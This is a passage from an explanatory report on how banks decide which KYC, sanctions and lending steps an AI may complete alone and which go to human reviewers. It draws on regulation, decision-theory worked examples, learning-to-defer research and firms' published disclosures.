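| Identity check | Unattended checks allowed; strict limits on automated refusals that use face data | Same approach to face data | No person required; bank must form a reasonable belief about identity | No person required; controls depend on risk |
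| Tracing of owners | No person required | No person required | No person required | No person required |
| Sanctions and political office | Screening can run alone; senior management must approve politically exposed persons | Same | Screening can run alone; no general duty of senior approval | Screening can run alone; senior management generally approves politically exposed persons |
| Adverse news | No person required; procedures must separate allegations from convictions | No person required | No person required | No person required |
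| Risk rating | Meaningful human intervention if the rating raises or lowers due diligence | No person required | No person required | No person required; controls depend on impact and autonomy |
| Account decision | Meaningful human intervention, for acceptances as well as refusals | Automation allowed; individuals can obtain human intervention | No person required | No person required; controls depend on impact and autonomy |
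| Affordability and credit score | For individuals, human oversight of the system from 2 December 2027; a score can itself be an automated decision | No person required; safeguards apply if the score amounts to a significant decision about an individual | No person required | Stronger controls |
| Loan decision and pricing | For individuals, automation only under the GDPR's exceptions, with human review on request; no general rule for companies | Automation allowed; individuals can obtain human intervention | No person required | Stronger controls; more autonomy means more risk to manage |
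| Notice to the applicant | Explanation of automated decisions; for accounts, nothing about reports of suspicion | Information about automated decisions; same secrecy about reports | Specific reasons for refused credit; same secrecy about reports | Explanation on request under the earlier principles; same secrecy about reports |

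## Decision theory: when sending a case to a person is worth the cost

Where the law leaves the choice open, a bank can use decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, to work out which cases are worth paying a person to review. The arithmetic is easy, but it needs numbers that are hard to find: the probability that the AI is wrong, the cost of each kind of error, the cost of a review, and how much the reviewer improves on the AI.

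### The reject option

Some early character-reading machines could decline to answer. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, in which the machine does not name the character. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) sets out the best rule for rejecting and the general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Under this rule, the machine passes a case on when the expected cost of its best answer exceeds the cost of rejection.

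*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a rule for when software should reject a case, which here means sending it to a person. If every error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the software should reject whenever its most likely answer has a probability of at most 1 − c. Suppose the software reading a customer's passport is unsure whether a digit is a 1 or a 7, and a wrong digit costs twenty times as much as an employee's check. Then c is 0.05, and the software should decide alone only if it is more than 95% sure.

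Loans need a more general rule, because approving a bad payer costs far more than refusing a good one. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives a rule in which the classifier calculates the expected loss of each possible answer and chooses the answer with the smallest. If even that loss exceeds the cost of rejecting, the classifier rejects the case, which here means sending it to a person.

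Both versions assign a fixed penalty to passing a case to a person. That is reasonable if the person is always right, or at least does equally well on every case, but loan officers make mistakes and do better on some cases than others.

### A worked loan example

In an example with invented figures, a bank is considering a loan smaller than Alder's. The bank earns 400 if the borrower repays and loses 4,000 if they default. A review costs 30. The reviewer declines 70% of the applicants who would default, but also 10% of those who would repay.

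Let p be the probability that the applicant would default. The bank has three options:

- Approving automatically is worth 400(1 − p) − 4,000p, which comes to 400 − 4,400p.
- Declining automatically is worth 0.
- Referring means that the reviewer approves 90% of the good payers and 30% of the would-be defaulters. After the cost of the review, this is worth 0.9 × 400(1 − p) − 0.3 × 4,000p − 30, or 330 − 1,560p.

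Without a reviewer, the bank should approve applications with a default probability below about 9.1% and decline those above it. With a reviewer, it should approve below about 2.5%, decline above about 21.2%, and refer the cases in between to a person.

| Probability of default | Approve | Decline | Refer | Best choice | Gain from referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 356 | 0 | 314 | Approve | −42 |
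| 4% | 224 | 0 | 268 | Refer | 44 |
| 9% | 4 | 0 | 190 | Refer | 186 |
| 15% | −260 | 0 | 96 | Refer | 96 |
| 25% | −700 | 0 | −60 | Decline | −60 |

The last column compares referral with the better of the two automatic choices. The gain is largest near 9.1%, where approving and declining are worth about the same and the reviewer's opinion is most likely to improve the result. The gain is negative for the riskiest applicants. At 25%, the reviewer would approve too many defaulters to justify the review.

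At a 1% risk of default, review loses the bank money even though the reviewer catches most bad loans. Out of 1,000 such applicants, 10 would default. She stops 7 of them, which saves the bank 28,000, but she also turns away 99 of the 990 good payers, which costs it 39,600. The bank loses 11,600 before it pays for the reviews. Even if her time were free, it shouldn't refer applicants whose risk of default is below about 1.4%.

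If the reviewer were infallible, referral would be worth 370 − 400p and would be the best choice for p from 0.75% to 92.5%, so nearly every file would go to her. Chow's fixed price implies this if the 30 is the only cost of a referral. A bank that assumes its reviewers are always right will therefore refer far too many files. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses a better formula, which counts the reviewer's errors and adds a fixed fee.

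### A reviewer who adds no information

Suppose the reviewer declines 10% of both groups. Referral is then worth 330 − 3,960p. It beats approval only when p is above 15.9% and beats declining only when p is below 8.3%, so it is never the best choice.

Even if a review cost nothing instead of 30, referral would be worth exactly nine-tenths as much as automatic approval, because the reviewer declines a tenth of the good loans along with a tenth of the bad ones. Review can add value only if she declines a larger share of defaulters than of good payers.

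How often reviewers override the AI does not show this. Among applicants with a 5% probability of default, the first reviewer declines 13% and the second declines 10%. A manager who sees only those figures might conclude that both reviewers are careful.

Real reviewers will fall somewhere in between, and the same person may be less accurate later in the day. If she catches only 40% of would-be defaulters by then, the range in which referral is worthwhile shrinks to between 4.3% and 12.0%. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) includes this effect in the referral rule. The system tracks how many cases the person has already handled, treats her accuracy as depending on that number, and keeps her workload between a lower and an upper limit.

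### More referrals than reviewers can handle

If 300 files a day fall between 2.5% and 21.2% and staff can review only 100, the bank should rank the files by the gain from referral and review the top 100. The other 200 get the better automatic choice, which is approval below 9.1% and refusal above it.

If the hundredth file has a gain of 100, the effect is the same as raising the cost of a review from 30 to 130, and the referral range narrows to probabilities of default between about 6.0% and 14.7%. A bank that instead ranked the files in the original range by probability of default, highest first, would start with those near 21%, where a review gains almost nothing.

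The amount at stake also matters. If every sum in the example, including the cost of review, is ten times larger, referring Alder at a default probability of 4% gains 436, while referring the small loan at 9% gains 186. But if Alder's file also takes ten times as long to read, the analyst could review ten of the small loans in that time and gain about 1,860. When time is scarce, the analyst should rank files by gain per hour.

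A referral also delays every file behind it in the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) accounts for that delay. In its setup, a language model answers questions, and the system can pass each one to a queue of experts. The system should do so when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of the review plus the extra waiting it causes. As the backlog grows, the AI therefore answers alone at lower levels of confidence, and once the queue is full, the system accepts every AI answer.

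Saketos and colleagues tested this on mathematics and medical questions and assumed that the experts are always right. The principle also applies to some steps in processing a customer file, but not all. On a busy day, a bank might reasonably accept a few more misread addresses. It should not clear more sanctions alerts because its analysts are behind, and would do better to let those applicants wait.

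### Learning to defer

Chow's rule depends only on the model's confidence. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, argued that a referral should also depend on who receives it. In one of their examples, a model is bad at recognising a rare form of skin cancer. If the doctor is even worse at it, the model should make the prediction despite its low confidence. Similarly, if an AI is unsure about the filings of Costa's holding company but no analyst can read the language, a referral gains little.

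Madras and colleagues called their method learning to defer. It replaces the model's fixed penalty for declining to decide with the reviewer's expected loss on each case. They proved that the fixed-penalty method is a special case of theirs, in which the reviewer's expected loss is always the same.

One experiment used court data on reoffending and a simulated decision-maker who had information that the model lacked. Reversing 30% of the decision-maker's judgments about younger defendants made it less accurate overall than the model, but combining the two still gave the best results. The system sent the decision-maker more cases from the older group, where its judgments were reliable, and fewer from the younger one. So a reviewer who is worse than the AI on average can still be worth having if the bank knows which kinds of cases she judges better.

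The method can also keep cases away from a reviewer who is biased against a group. But if an applicant's age or sex determines whether a person looks at the file, a lender's referral rule may itself be unlawful discrimination.

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) considered the simplest case, in which all errors cost the same and a review costs nothing. The system should then defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the AI. They treated "defer" as one more possible answer and gave a formula to minimise during training. They proved that minimising it leads to the best rule if the model is flexible enough and has enough data.

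They also argued for training the AI and the referral rule together. A simple model can't be good at everything, so it should concentrate on the cases that the reviewer handles badly and leave the others to her. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) objects that this produces an AI that is weakest on the cases it normally refers to people. If half the analysts are ill, the AI has to decide those cases anyway. For a bank whose staffing changes from week to week, this is a good reason to train the two separately.

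### Simulated teams of fraud analysts

Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, applied the idea to a team of analysts. One model estimates the probability that an application to open a bank account is fraudulent. A second estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, without giving any analyst more than she can handle. Assigning cases one at a time would be worse, because the best analyst might reach her limit on cases a colleague could have decided just as well.

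The test used a million synthetic applications modelled on real ones, 1.1% of them fraudulent, and nine synthetic analysts. An alert model first picked out suspicious applications, and the system divided these among the analysts and a classifier. In the setting with the fewest alerts and the central assumption about costs, the cost of errors per 100 cases was 4.58 when the classifier decided everything, 4.0 when the system assigned cases at random, 3.63 with an earlier method of learning to defer, and 3.4 with the new one. Across all six settings, the new method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average, though in one it did no better than random assignment.

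These results are evidence about how to assign cases. They don't show that analysts improve on software, because the experimenters built each analyst to do better, on average, than automatically rejecting every flagged application. In two of the six settings, the model of the analysts was also worse than chance at predicting which of their judgments would be correct.

*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) compared a model working alone with several ways of using a team of analysts, on a related dataset with 50 synthetic analysts and 300 test scenarios. The total cost of errors was 918 for the model alone. It fell to about 750 under a simple rule: decline the riskiest 5% automatically, send the next-riskiest cases to randomly chosen analysts until their time runs out, and accept the rest. Modelling each analyst individually did worse than this rule, at about 765 to 790, possibly because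 the training data contained too few frauds to show who was good at spotting them.

Three other results from FiFAR bear on how a bank should use its staff:

- Letting analysts review up to half of all applications instead of a fifth made almost no difference to the cost. The extra cases were low-risk, so there was little for a person to correct.
- Under the simple rule, a team strongly swayed by the model's score brought the cost down only to about 815, while a standard team reached about 740. An analyst who mostly agrees with the AI adds little information.
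- A team biased against older applicants had a slightly lower total cost than the standard team. But it wrongly refused people over 50 four to five times as often as younger people, compared with about three times for the standard team.

The third result shows a weakness of the whole approach. A total cost does not show whom the errors affect, so a bank that looks only at the total may prefer the team that discriminates more.

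Assigning cases well can also be unfair to the analysts. If the system sends the hardest cases to the best analyst, her error rate goes up. Alves and colleagues (2024) suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which makes performance comparable and provides fresh data. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) estimates during normal operation who is good at which cases, while keeping each person's workload within their long-run capacity.

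### Calibration

The worked example assumes the probability of default is known. In practice a model estimates it, and the estimate is useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that among applicants it scores at 4%, about 4% default. A model can rank applicants correctly by risk and still be badly calibrated.

Suppose the model estimates a 2% probability of default for applicants whose real probability is 4%. The bank approves them without review, because at 2% a review isn't worth the money. This leaves the bank about 44 worse off per applicant than if it had referred them for review.

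Chow's rule requires exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says are impossible to obtain in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when the probability estimates are wrong, the rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and proposes a separate threshold for each type of case.

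A bank can check calibration by counting defaults, but it needs a lot of loans to do so. Among 400 borrowers scored at 2.5%, it should expect 10 defaults but could easily see anything from 4 to 16 by chance. So with 400 loans, the bank can barely distinguish a true default rate of 1% from one of 4%, and those two rates call for different decisions in the example.

Language models add a further problem because they often provide no probability. One workaround, which Saketos and colleagues use, is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree, though high agreement does not guarantee that the answer is right. Likewise, when a news-screening agent scores an article 0.8, the bank can't read that as an 80% chance that the article is about the right Daniel Costa until it has checked many such scores against the correct answers.

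### Missing outcomes for refused applicants

Checking calibration also requires outcomes, which a bank has only for the loans it made. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) describes the same problem in hiring, where an employer never sees how a rejected candidate would have performed.

The gap can be very large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines applications from 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. The lender issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default, and rejected 337,277 applications. About 46% of all applications had a credit score below 660, and none of those led to a loan, so any default rate for that group is a guess based on people with better scores. The records also differ, because those for rejected applications give the amount requested, while those for loans may give an amount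 that the lender had already reduced.

Lenders have tried to fill the gap with reject inference, methods for estimating how refused applicants would have behaved. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) applies one such method to a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and saw 169 defaults. The bank had refused the people it considered most likely to default, so the missing cases differ systematically from the observed ones. The paper concludes that the data cannot identify what the method is meant to correct.

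It also cites a finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that repeating reject inference as a model is retrained can raise accuracy while sharply reducing the share of defaulters the model catches. The German figures show how this can happen. A model that predicted no defaults among the 4,000 accepted applicants would catch no defaulters but still be right about 96% of the time.

A model's agreement with past refusals does not show that the refusals were correct. *AI-BAAM* (2025), on small-business lending in Malaysia, used a model trained on approved applicants to score 264 refused ones. The model rated 97% of them as high risk, and the paper infers that the refusals rested on genuine signs of credit risk. But nobody knows how many of the 264 would have repaid, so the model and the lender could both be wrong about the same people. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*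 (2025) reports research in which tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresented how accurate and fair lending algorithms were for all applicants.

Human review can make the data even more misleading. If the first reviewer from the example reviews 1,000 applicants with a 5% probability of default, she approves 855 good payers and 15 defaulters, so the default rate among the approved loans is only 1.7%. If the bank retrains its model on those loans without accounting for her review, the model will score similar applicants at 1.7% instead of 5%. The bank will then approve them automatically, which is worth 180 per file, although referring them to her is worth 252.

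This is hard to correct for if the reviewer knew something that is not in the data, such as a large order Alder had just won. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that the data then support only a range of possible answers, at least for some ways of measuring loss.

Two remedies help in part. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the differences between decision-makers. If a strict officer refuses an applicant whom a lenient colleague would have approved, the colleague's loans to similar people suggest whether the applicant would have repaid. This works best when the bank assigns files to officers at random, and it can't help with a group that every officer refuses. The other remedy is to approve a few applicants whom the model would decline. In the worked example, 100 loans at a 25% probability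 of default would cost the bank an expected 70,000. A bank might still accept that cost once if it suspects that its cut-off is badly wrong.

### Unknown costs and rare errors in KYC

The credit team can at least estimate the 400 and the 4,000 from its accounts, but nobody has a comparable figure for the account decision. Suppose one applicant in 10,000 is a launderer, a review costs 30, and the reviewer is never wrong. Reviewing every applicant then pays if a false clearance costs more than 300,000. A bank that puts this cost at 100,000 should review nobody, and one that puts it at 10 million should review everyone. Both estimates are defensible, since a fine may never come or may be enormous.

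The simulated fraud studies avoided this difficulty by working backwards. They first allowed the model to wrongly flag 5% of honest applicants, then calculated how bad accepting a fraudster would have to be, relative to refusing an honest person, for that limit to be right. In the 2024 study, accepting one fraudster was roughly as bad as refusing 18 honest people. A bank can do the same calculation with its current thresholds and ask its managers whether they would defend the implied ratio.

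The reviewer's accuracy is also harder to measure than in lending. If one file in 10,000 belongs to a launderer, a sample of 1,000 files has about a 90% chance of containing none. The bank could recheck all 1,000 and learn how often its analysts refuse honest customers, but almost nothing about how often they catch launderers. An error may be discovered only years later, if at all, when the model has been replaced and the analyst has changed jobs.

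Sanctions and fraud alerts are a little easier, because the bank gets an analyst's verdict on each alert it refers, though not on those the AI closes. Saketos and colleagues studied this kind of feedback. They found that if the AI happens to do well on the first few cases of some type, the system may rate it as reliable and stop referring them, so it gets no more verdicts that could correct the mistake. Their solution is to treat the AI as less reliable than its record suggests until enough verdicts have accumulated. A bank doing this would refer almost all alerts of a new type at first, then slowly refer fewer. The system would still repeat the analysts' mistakes, because their verdicts are its only evidence.

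### When the law requires a person anyway

Where the law requires human review, a case must go to a person whatever the calculation shows. In the EU, a politically exposed customer's file goes to a senior manager regardless of the probabilities, and under the stricter reading of Article 76(5) every acceptance also goes to a person. In the fraud studies, each analyst's workload is a limit that the solver may not exceed. A bank could enter legal duties as constraints in the same way, by marking the cases that must go to a person, and the system would then optimise only the rest.

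If the law required a person to review every loan in the example, the bank would lose about 42 on each applicant with a 1% probability of default, or about 66 with the reviewer who declines 10% of all applicants. Mandatory reviews also take time away from other files. If routine acceptances use 27 of the team's 40 hours a day, only 13 are left for the cases where a person is most likely to change the outcome.

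The calculation so far has counted only the bank's money, so it does not show that the duty is a mistake. When the reviewer turns away a good payer, the bank loses 400 and the applicant's loss counts as zero. If a wrongful refusal also costs the applicant 600, and we leave aside the harm to people who take on loans they cannot repay, referral is the best choice from about 4.5% to 41%, instead of from 2.5% to 21.2%. On this count, a person should first read the files of many applicants whom the bank would prefer to decline automatically.

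## Company disclosures and surveys: which steps firms delegate and how they choose

Few firms publish the probabilities and costs needed for such a calculation. Firms do publish their criteria for deciding what an AI may do alone, and some describe systems they already use. Nearly all of this is self-reported, so the firm chooses what to disclose, and usually no outsider has checked the figures.

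### The criteria firms use

In July 2026, JPMorganChase submitted its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The bank proposes "escalation boundaries" for AI agents, which are the points at which an agent must stop, ask for confirmation or leave the matter to a person. It says these boundaries should reflect an action's consequences, reversibility, sensitivity and external impact. A firm might prohibit some actions, require one or two people to approve others, and add further controls elsewhere. The bank is still building this framework, and the submission does not name any onboarding step that an agent may complete alone.

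Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has written a voluntary framework for all industries. The January version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and when an agent does something unusual. Users may also set their own limits, such as a maximum purchase amount. The framework treats the severity of a possible error separately from its likelihood.

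For financial firms, MAS's guidelines call for a similar assessment. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* reports that the draft version named impact, complexity and reliance as the three factors. MindForge, a consortium of financial and technology firms that MAS launched, has written handbooks on how to apply the guidelines. Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* lists 17 topics in the executive edition, including assessing the "materiality" of each use of AI (roughly, how much it matters if the system fails) and matching the controls to it. A longer handbook on putting this into practice followed in March 2026. It tells firms to adjust the measures to their business, their use of AI and their appetite for risk, so two banks can follow it and still require human approval at different steps.

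Between them, these documents supply six criteria that a bank could apply to Alder's file:

- Harm to the customer. A wrongful refusal could leave Alder unable to pay its staff. A second request for the same bank statement would only annoy the owners.
- Money at risk. The bank can lose 50,000 on the loan, and far more can pass through an account it should never have opened.
- Reversibility. Staff can correct a misspelt address in a minute. An action becomes harder to undo once it creates obligations to someone else, as a signed loan agreement does.
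- Uncertainty. Errors are more likely when a task has many steps, when the agent plans its own route, or when it reads material from outside the bank. A news search exposes the agent to the open web, where somebody could plant text to mislead it.
- Legal effect. Some actions create liability, and some decisions require a person by law.
- Reliance on the AI. This covers how much autonomy the system has and how closely people oversee the process around it.

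Reliance on the AI is an awkward criterion for rating a step's risk, because the bank is using the rating to decide how much to rely on the AI. A planned sign-off makes a step look low-risk, and the low rating may later seem to justify dropping the sign-off. The bank can avoid this by rating the step as if nobody would check the AI's work, and then deciding whether to add a person.

Lee Wan Sie, IMDA's director for AI governance and safety, warns in The Asian Banker's *How much authority should banks give AI agents?* that if an agent needs a person's approval only above a set amount, the many small transactions it approves alone can add up to a large exposure. If a bank automatically approves loans below 5,000, for example, 2,000 such loans could put nearly 10 million at risk, and a fraudster who knows the limit could ask for 4,900. The bank has to monitor the total and the pattern of applications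 as well as the size of each loan.

### A published example of sorting

IMDA's May 2026 update gives a detailed example from outside finance. Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, let an AI agent handle its internal IT requests. Before the launch, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

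The agent alone handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets. The requester confirms the result, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample of cases. For another 30%, the agent finds the likely cause and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it first. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

A bank could copy this method, but it shouldn't expect the same percentages. Many of the agent's mistakes come to light without an audit because an employee whose password still doesn't work will complain within minutes, whereas nobody complains about a sanctions alert that the AI wrongly closed.

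Even when a firm has too many sanctions alerts for people to review, the backlog is not evidence that the AI can safely close them alone.

### The criteria applied to Alder's file

The table below applies the six criteria at an EU bank after July 2027, using the stricter reading of Article 76(5). It compares Alder with a simpler company that has one local owner and wants a small loan. The entries are illustrative and are not any firm's policy.

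"Automatic" means the software completes the step without routine review, and "automatic with sampling" adds later checks on some files. "Human only" is stricter than sign-off because a person makes the judgment without a recommendation from the AI, though the AI may collect the papers.

| Step | Simpler company | Alder | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Document capture | Automatic with sampling | Automatic with sampling | Misread fields are easy to correct if staff find them early |
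| 2. Identity check | Automatic with sampling | Automatic with sampling; sign-off if a face match fails | An impostor could get an account, and a false failure could shut out an honest owner |
| 3. Company registry lookup | Automatic | Automatic | Anyone can repeat the lookup and compare the answer |
| 4. Tracing of owners | Automatic with sampling | Sign-off | The foreign holding company adds uncertainty, and the bank will not screen an owner it has missed |
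| 5. Sanctions and political office | Automatic with sampling | Sign-off on Costa's alert; human only for senior approval if he has political ties | A false clearance can do great harm and may never come to light |
| 6. Adverse news | Automatic with sampling | Sign-off | Costa's name is common, and an article may concern someone else |
| 7. Risk rating | Automatic with sampling if the level of checks stays the same | Sign-off | A higher rating changes the level of due diligence |
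| 8. Account decision | Sign-off | Sign-off | Legal effect |
| 9. Affordability calculation | Automatic | Automatic with sampling | The arithmetic is repeatable, but a larger loan depends more on forecasts |
| 10. Credit score | Automatic with sampling | Automatic with sampling | The bank can compare scores with later defaults |
| 11. Loan decision and pricing | Automatic with sampling | Sign-off | The amount at risk, and the effect of a refusal on the business |
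| 12. Notice to the applicant | Automatic | Automatic; human only if the bank has reported a suspicion | A careless explanation could reveal a secret report |

For most steps, the bank has to classify the step first and then the individual case, because AI can often handle some cases alone while others need a person. A name search that finds nothing resembling the simpler company's owner can run alone, but the same search on Costa produces an alert that somebody should read.

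The sign-offs take less work than their number suggests. One analyst can deal with Alder's ownership, the sanctions alert, the news, the rating and the account in a single sitting, because they require much of the same evidence. A credit officer would then approve the loan. If five colleagues each handled a separate approval screen, the bank would pay for more reading and nobody would see the whole file.

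The account decision for the simpler company is the most debatable entry. Most of the criteria favour automation, because the evidence is clear, the company is local and the bank can close the account later. Only the legal criterion clearly requires a person, and a British bank could reasonably accept such companies automatically and check a sample instead. JPMorganChase similarly considers that periodic review or spot-checking may be enough for low-risk uses in general.

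Clearing names automatically is also debatable. A bank might allow it when the listed person is 80 and the applicant is 30, but require an analyst's review whenever a birth date is missing. How much the bank can leave to the AI depends on the quality of both the data and the model.

### Who decides in the systems that banks describe

OCBC, a large Singapore bank, has disclosed more than most about its onboarding system, HELIOS, an AI agent system for its private banking arm, Bank of Singapore. HELIOS researches prospective clients in several languages, runs background checks and points out missing information, so the relationship manager can ask for it at the first meeting. The Straits Times' *Singapore banks using AI to vet private banking clients, speed up onboarding* reports that the median time to open an account has fallen from more than 30 business days to 15.

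OCBC's head of legal and compliance, Loretta Yuen, said that relationship managers and internal review teams remain responsible for all reviews, judgments and decisions. In the terms used for Alder's file, HELIOS gathers information and partly assesses it, but people decide, and no account opens unless someone acts on the findings.

The improvement in speed is plausible but hard to attribute to HELIOS. Bank of Singapore had onboarded only about 50 clients through the system when it published the figure, and about a quarter of its relationship managers had used it. If those managers were keener or had simpler clients, some of the difference would not be due to the AI. OCBC did not publish a comparison of similar clients onboarded with and without HELIOS.

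An earlier OCBC tool has a similar division of work. It drafts reports on how a client became wealthy, which private banks need in order to judge whether the money is legitimate. Relationship managers review and refine each draft before sending it to an internal review team (The Straits Times, 2025). Designated reviewers give the final validation, according to Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems*, which summarises IMDA's case study of the tool.

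The sequence gives the bank two reviews, but the first reviewer is the manager who wants the client. The second review is more independent, though it is less useful if the team reads only the polished report instead of going back to the underlying documents.

HELIOS may also influence who applies. Koh Sinyee, a compliance consultant, told the newspaper that the system helps OCBC concentrate on prospects it is confident it can onboard. HELIOS also maps clients' connections, and OCBC uses these maps to find new clients. A wealthy person whom HELIOS wrongly links to a scandal might never hear from the bank, and no refusal would be recorded because they never applied. Even if people make the decisions, as OCBC says, this earlier selection could be left largely to software.

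A compliance team that supplies sales leads has an interest in those leads becoming customers, and a reviewer may find it harder to refuse someone her own department recommended. OCBC presents this arrangement as an advantage, and it may be one if the team rejects unsuitable people earlier.

Jan Ondrus, a professor of information systems at ESSEC Business School, also pointed out that the wealthiest clients are often the least visible online, so a search may find little about them. An AI that treats an empty result as reassuring would clear the people the bank knows least about. In Alder's case, if a search on Costa finds nothing, the bank should ask him for documents.

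Other Singapore banks have published less about who decides. DBS said that it halved its overall onboarding time and took on 20% more new wealthy clients in the first five months of 2026. UOB said that it can open a private banking account within seven days for a client with a straightforward profile, and that "human accountability" remains central. That phrase does not make clear which decisions a person must approve. JPMorganChase defines accountability as an identifiable person owning a system and its results, and oversight as how people monitor, review or stop the system. Under these definitions, a bank could name an executive accountable for 10,000 automatic decisions that nobody had reviewed.

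At its investor day in May 2025, JPMorganChase said that 3,000 people had processed about 155,000 KYC files in 2022, and that it expected to process about 230,000 in 2025 with a fifth fewer staff. Files per employee would rise from roughly 52 to 96. The bank credited AI among other changes, but these figures do not show what the software decides, because the increase could come from faster document collection or from less review.

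Goldman Sachs has described a project at an earlier stage. In February 2026 its chief information officer, Marco Argenti, told CNBC that engineers from the AI company Anthropic had spent six months at the bank helping build agents. Some would account for trades, and others would help vet and onboard clients. Argenti called the agents digital co-workers, as OCBC does with HELIOS. That label could fit an assistant that drafts a memo or a system that opens an account. JPMorganChase advises against calling agents "synthetic employees" and would rather firms specify how they attribute and oversee agents' actions.

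Incore Bank, a Swiss bank that provides banking services to other businesses, has tested how much of the preparation of KYC files agents can do before a person makes the final decision. The figure in PYMNTS's *Incore Bank's AI Hits 99% Accuracy on KYC Checks* is therefore not evidence that the AI would reach the right decision about 99 customers in 100, since deciding whether someone is a launderer is much harder than reading their documents correctly.

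Even for reading documents, it matters whether accuracy is measured per field or per file. If an AI reads each field with 99% accuracy and its errors are independent, about 40% of files with 50 fields will contain at least one mistake. Most of those mistakes may be trivial, such as a missing hyphen, but one wrong digit in Costa's birth date could make the sanctions check unreliable.

The banks that say who decides describe people making the final decision, at least for wealthy or corporate clients. Banks can afford to have a person review these clients. A private bank may earn thousands a year from a client, while a basic savings account may earn less than the analyst's time costs. HELIOS is therefore poor evidence of how banks treat ordinary applicants.

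### Shares of automatic loans and insurance policies

Consumer lenders delegate much more. Upstart, a US company whose models assess borrowers for banks and credit unions, regularly publishes the share of its loans that are fully automated, which was about nine in ten in 2024. Upstart counts a personal loan as fully automated if the company requires no human involvement from the first request for an interest rate to the payment of the money.

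The published share is a percentage of completed loans. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a rate, 200 of them get a loan, and 180 of those loans involve no employee. The published share would be 90%, but those 180 loans went to only 18% of the people who asked. The 800 who got no loan may have been refused automatically, disliked the price or given up when an employee asked for more documents. In 2024, fewer than one in five rate requests on Upstart's platform became a loan.

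Upstart's figure is therefore hard to compare with the one for the KYC system described by Guda and colleagues, which decided about four in five of all its cases without human review. An applicant who wants to know how likely a person is to review their case needs a figure that covers all cases. Upstart's figure is more useful to an investor, who can use it to gauge how much staff time each completed loan requires.

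Upstart's share is also a poor guide to how lenders would handle a company like Alder, because most of Upstart's loans go to individuals, and it can collect similar data on each of them. Alder's ability to repay depends on its contracts, its customers and the price of timber. A lender would have fewer comparable cases and more money at risk on each one. Even a lender that automates nearly all personal loans might therefore reasonably send Alder to a credit officer.

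Life insurers use automatic acceptance in a similar way. An applicant answers health questions, and fixed rules or a model either offer cover at once or refer the case to an underwriter. An insurer's rate of automatic acceptance depends on who applies as well as on how much the insurer is willing to delegate. Suppose its rules accept 85% of applicants aged 30 and 50% of those aged 60. The overall rate is 78% if four-fifths of applicants are 30 and the rest are 60, but 57% if those proportions are reversed. An insurer can therefore raise its published rate by advertising to younger people.

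A system that accepts a high share of applicants automatically may still not refuse anyone automatically. An insurer, for example, may accept healthy applicants without review and send everyone else to an underwriter. A lender that automates both decisions exposes applicants to mistaken refusals as well as mistaken acceptances. Comparing the two firms requires separate figures for automatic acceptances, automatic refusals and referrals.

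### What surveys measure

In 2024, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how UK financial firms treat their customers, surveyed firms about their use of AI. Of the 118 firms that responded, including banks and insurers, three-quarters said they already used AI, up from 58% in the 2022 survey, and another 10% planned to start within three years.

Firms told the regulators that 55% of uses involved some degree of automated decision-making. Of these, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system could make a range of decisions alone but was designed to involve a person in critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous.

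The 2% figure is the share of AI uses that were fully autonomous, not the share of decisions that AI made alone. A bank might have 50 AI tools, of which 49 help staff write emails or search documents and one blocks suspicious card payments without human approval. Only 2% of its uses would be fully autonomous, but that one tool could make a million decisions a day. The firms also classified their own systems, so one may call a process autonomous that another would call supervised.

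As of October 2026, the survey is mainly a baseline, because firms answered it before most of the agent projects described above had begun. A survey with questions about particular steps would better show what firms delegate. It could cover, for example, the share of sanctions alerts that software closes alone and the number of refused applicants whose cases a person reviewed.

US insurance data have similar limits. The association of state insurance regulators surveyed 161 life insurers in 2023, and 58% said they were using AI, planning to use it or exploring it. That figure combines insurers that already use a model to price policies with insurers that have only discussed using a chatbot.

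A single bank's figures can be more informative about the spread of AI agents than a survey, which would record a system only as "in use". The Straits Times reports that more than 100 Bank of Singapore managers had used HELIOS and had onboarded about 50 clients with it over five months, a modest start. The bank planned to give all its relationship managers access by the end of September 2026 and to extend HELIOS to monitoring existing customers by mid-2027.

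### What human oversight costs

If agents do more of the preparation, human checking makes up a larger share of the remaining cost. McKinsey estimated in an October 2026 report that human oversight accounts for 70–75% of the variable cost of running an agent on a customer-service task in banking. Tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for, account for 20–25%, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption*.

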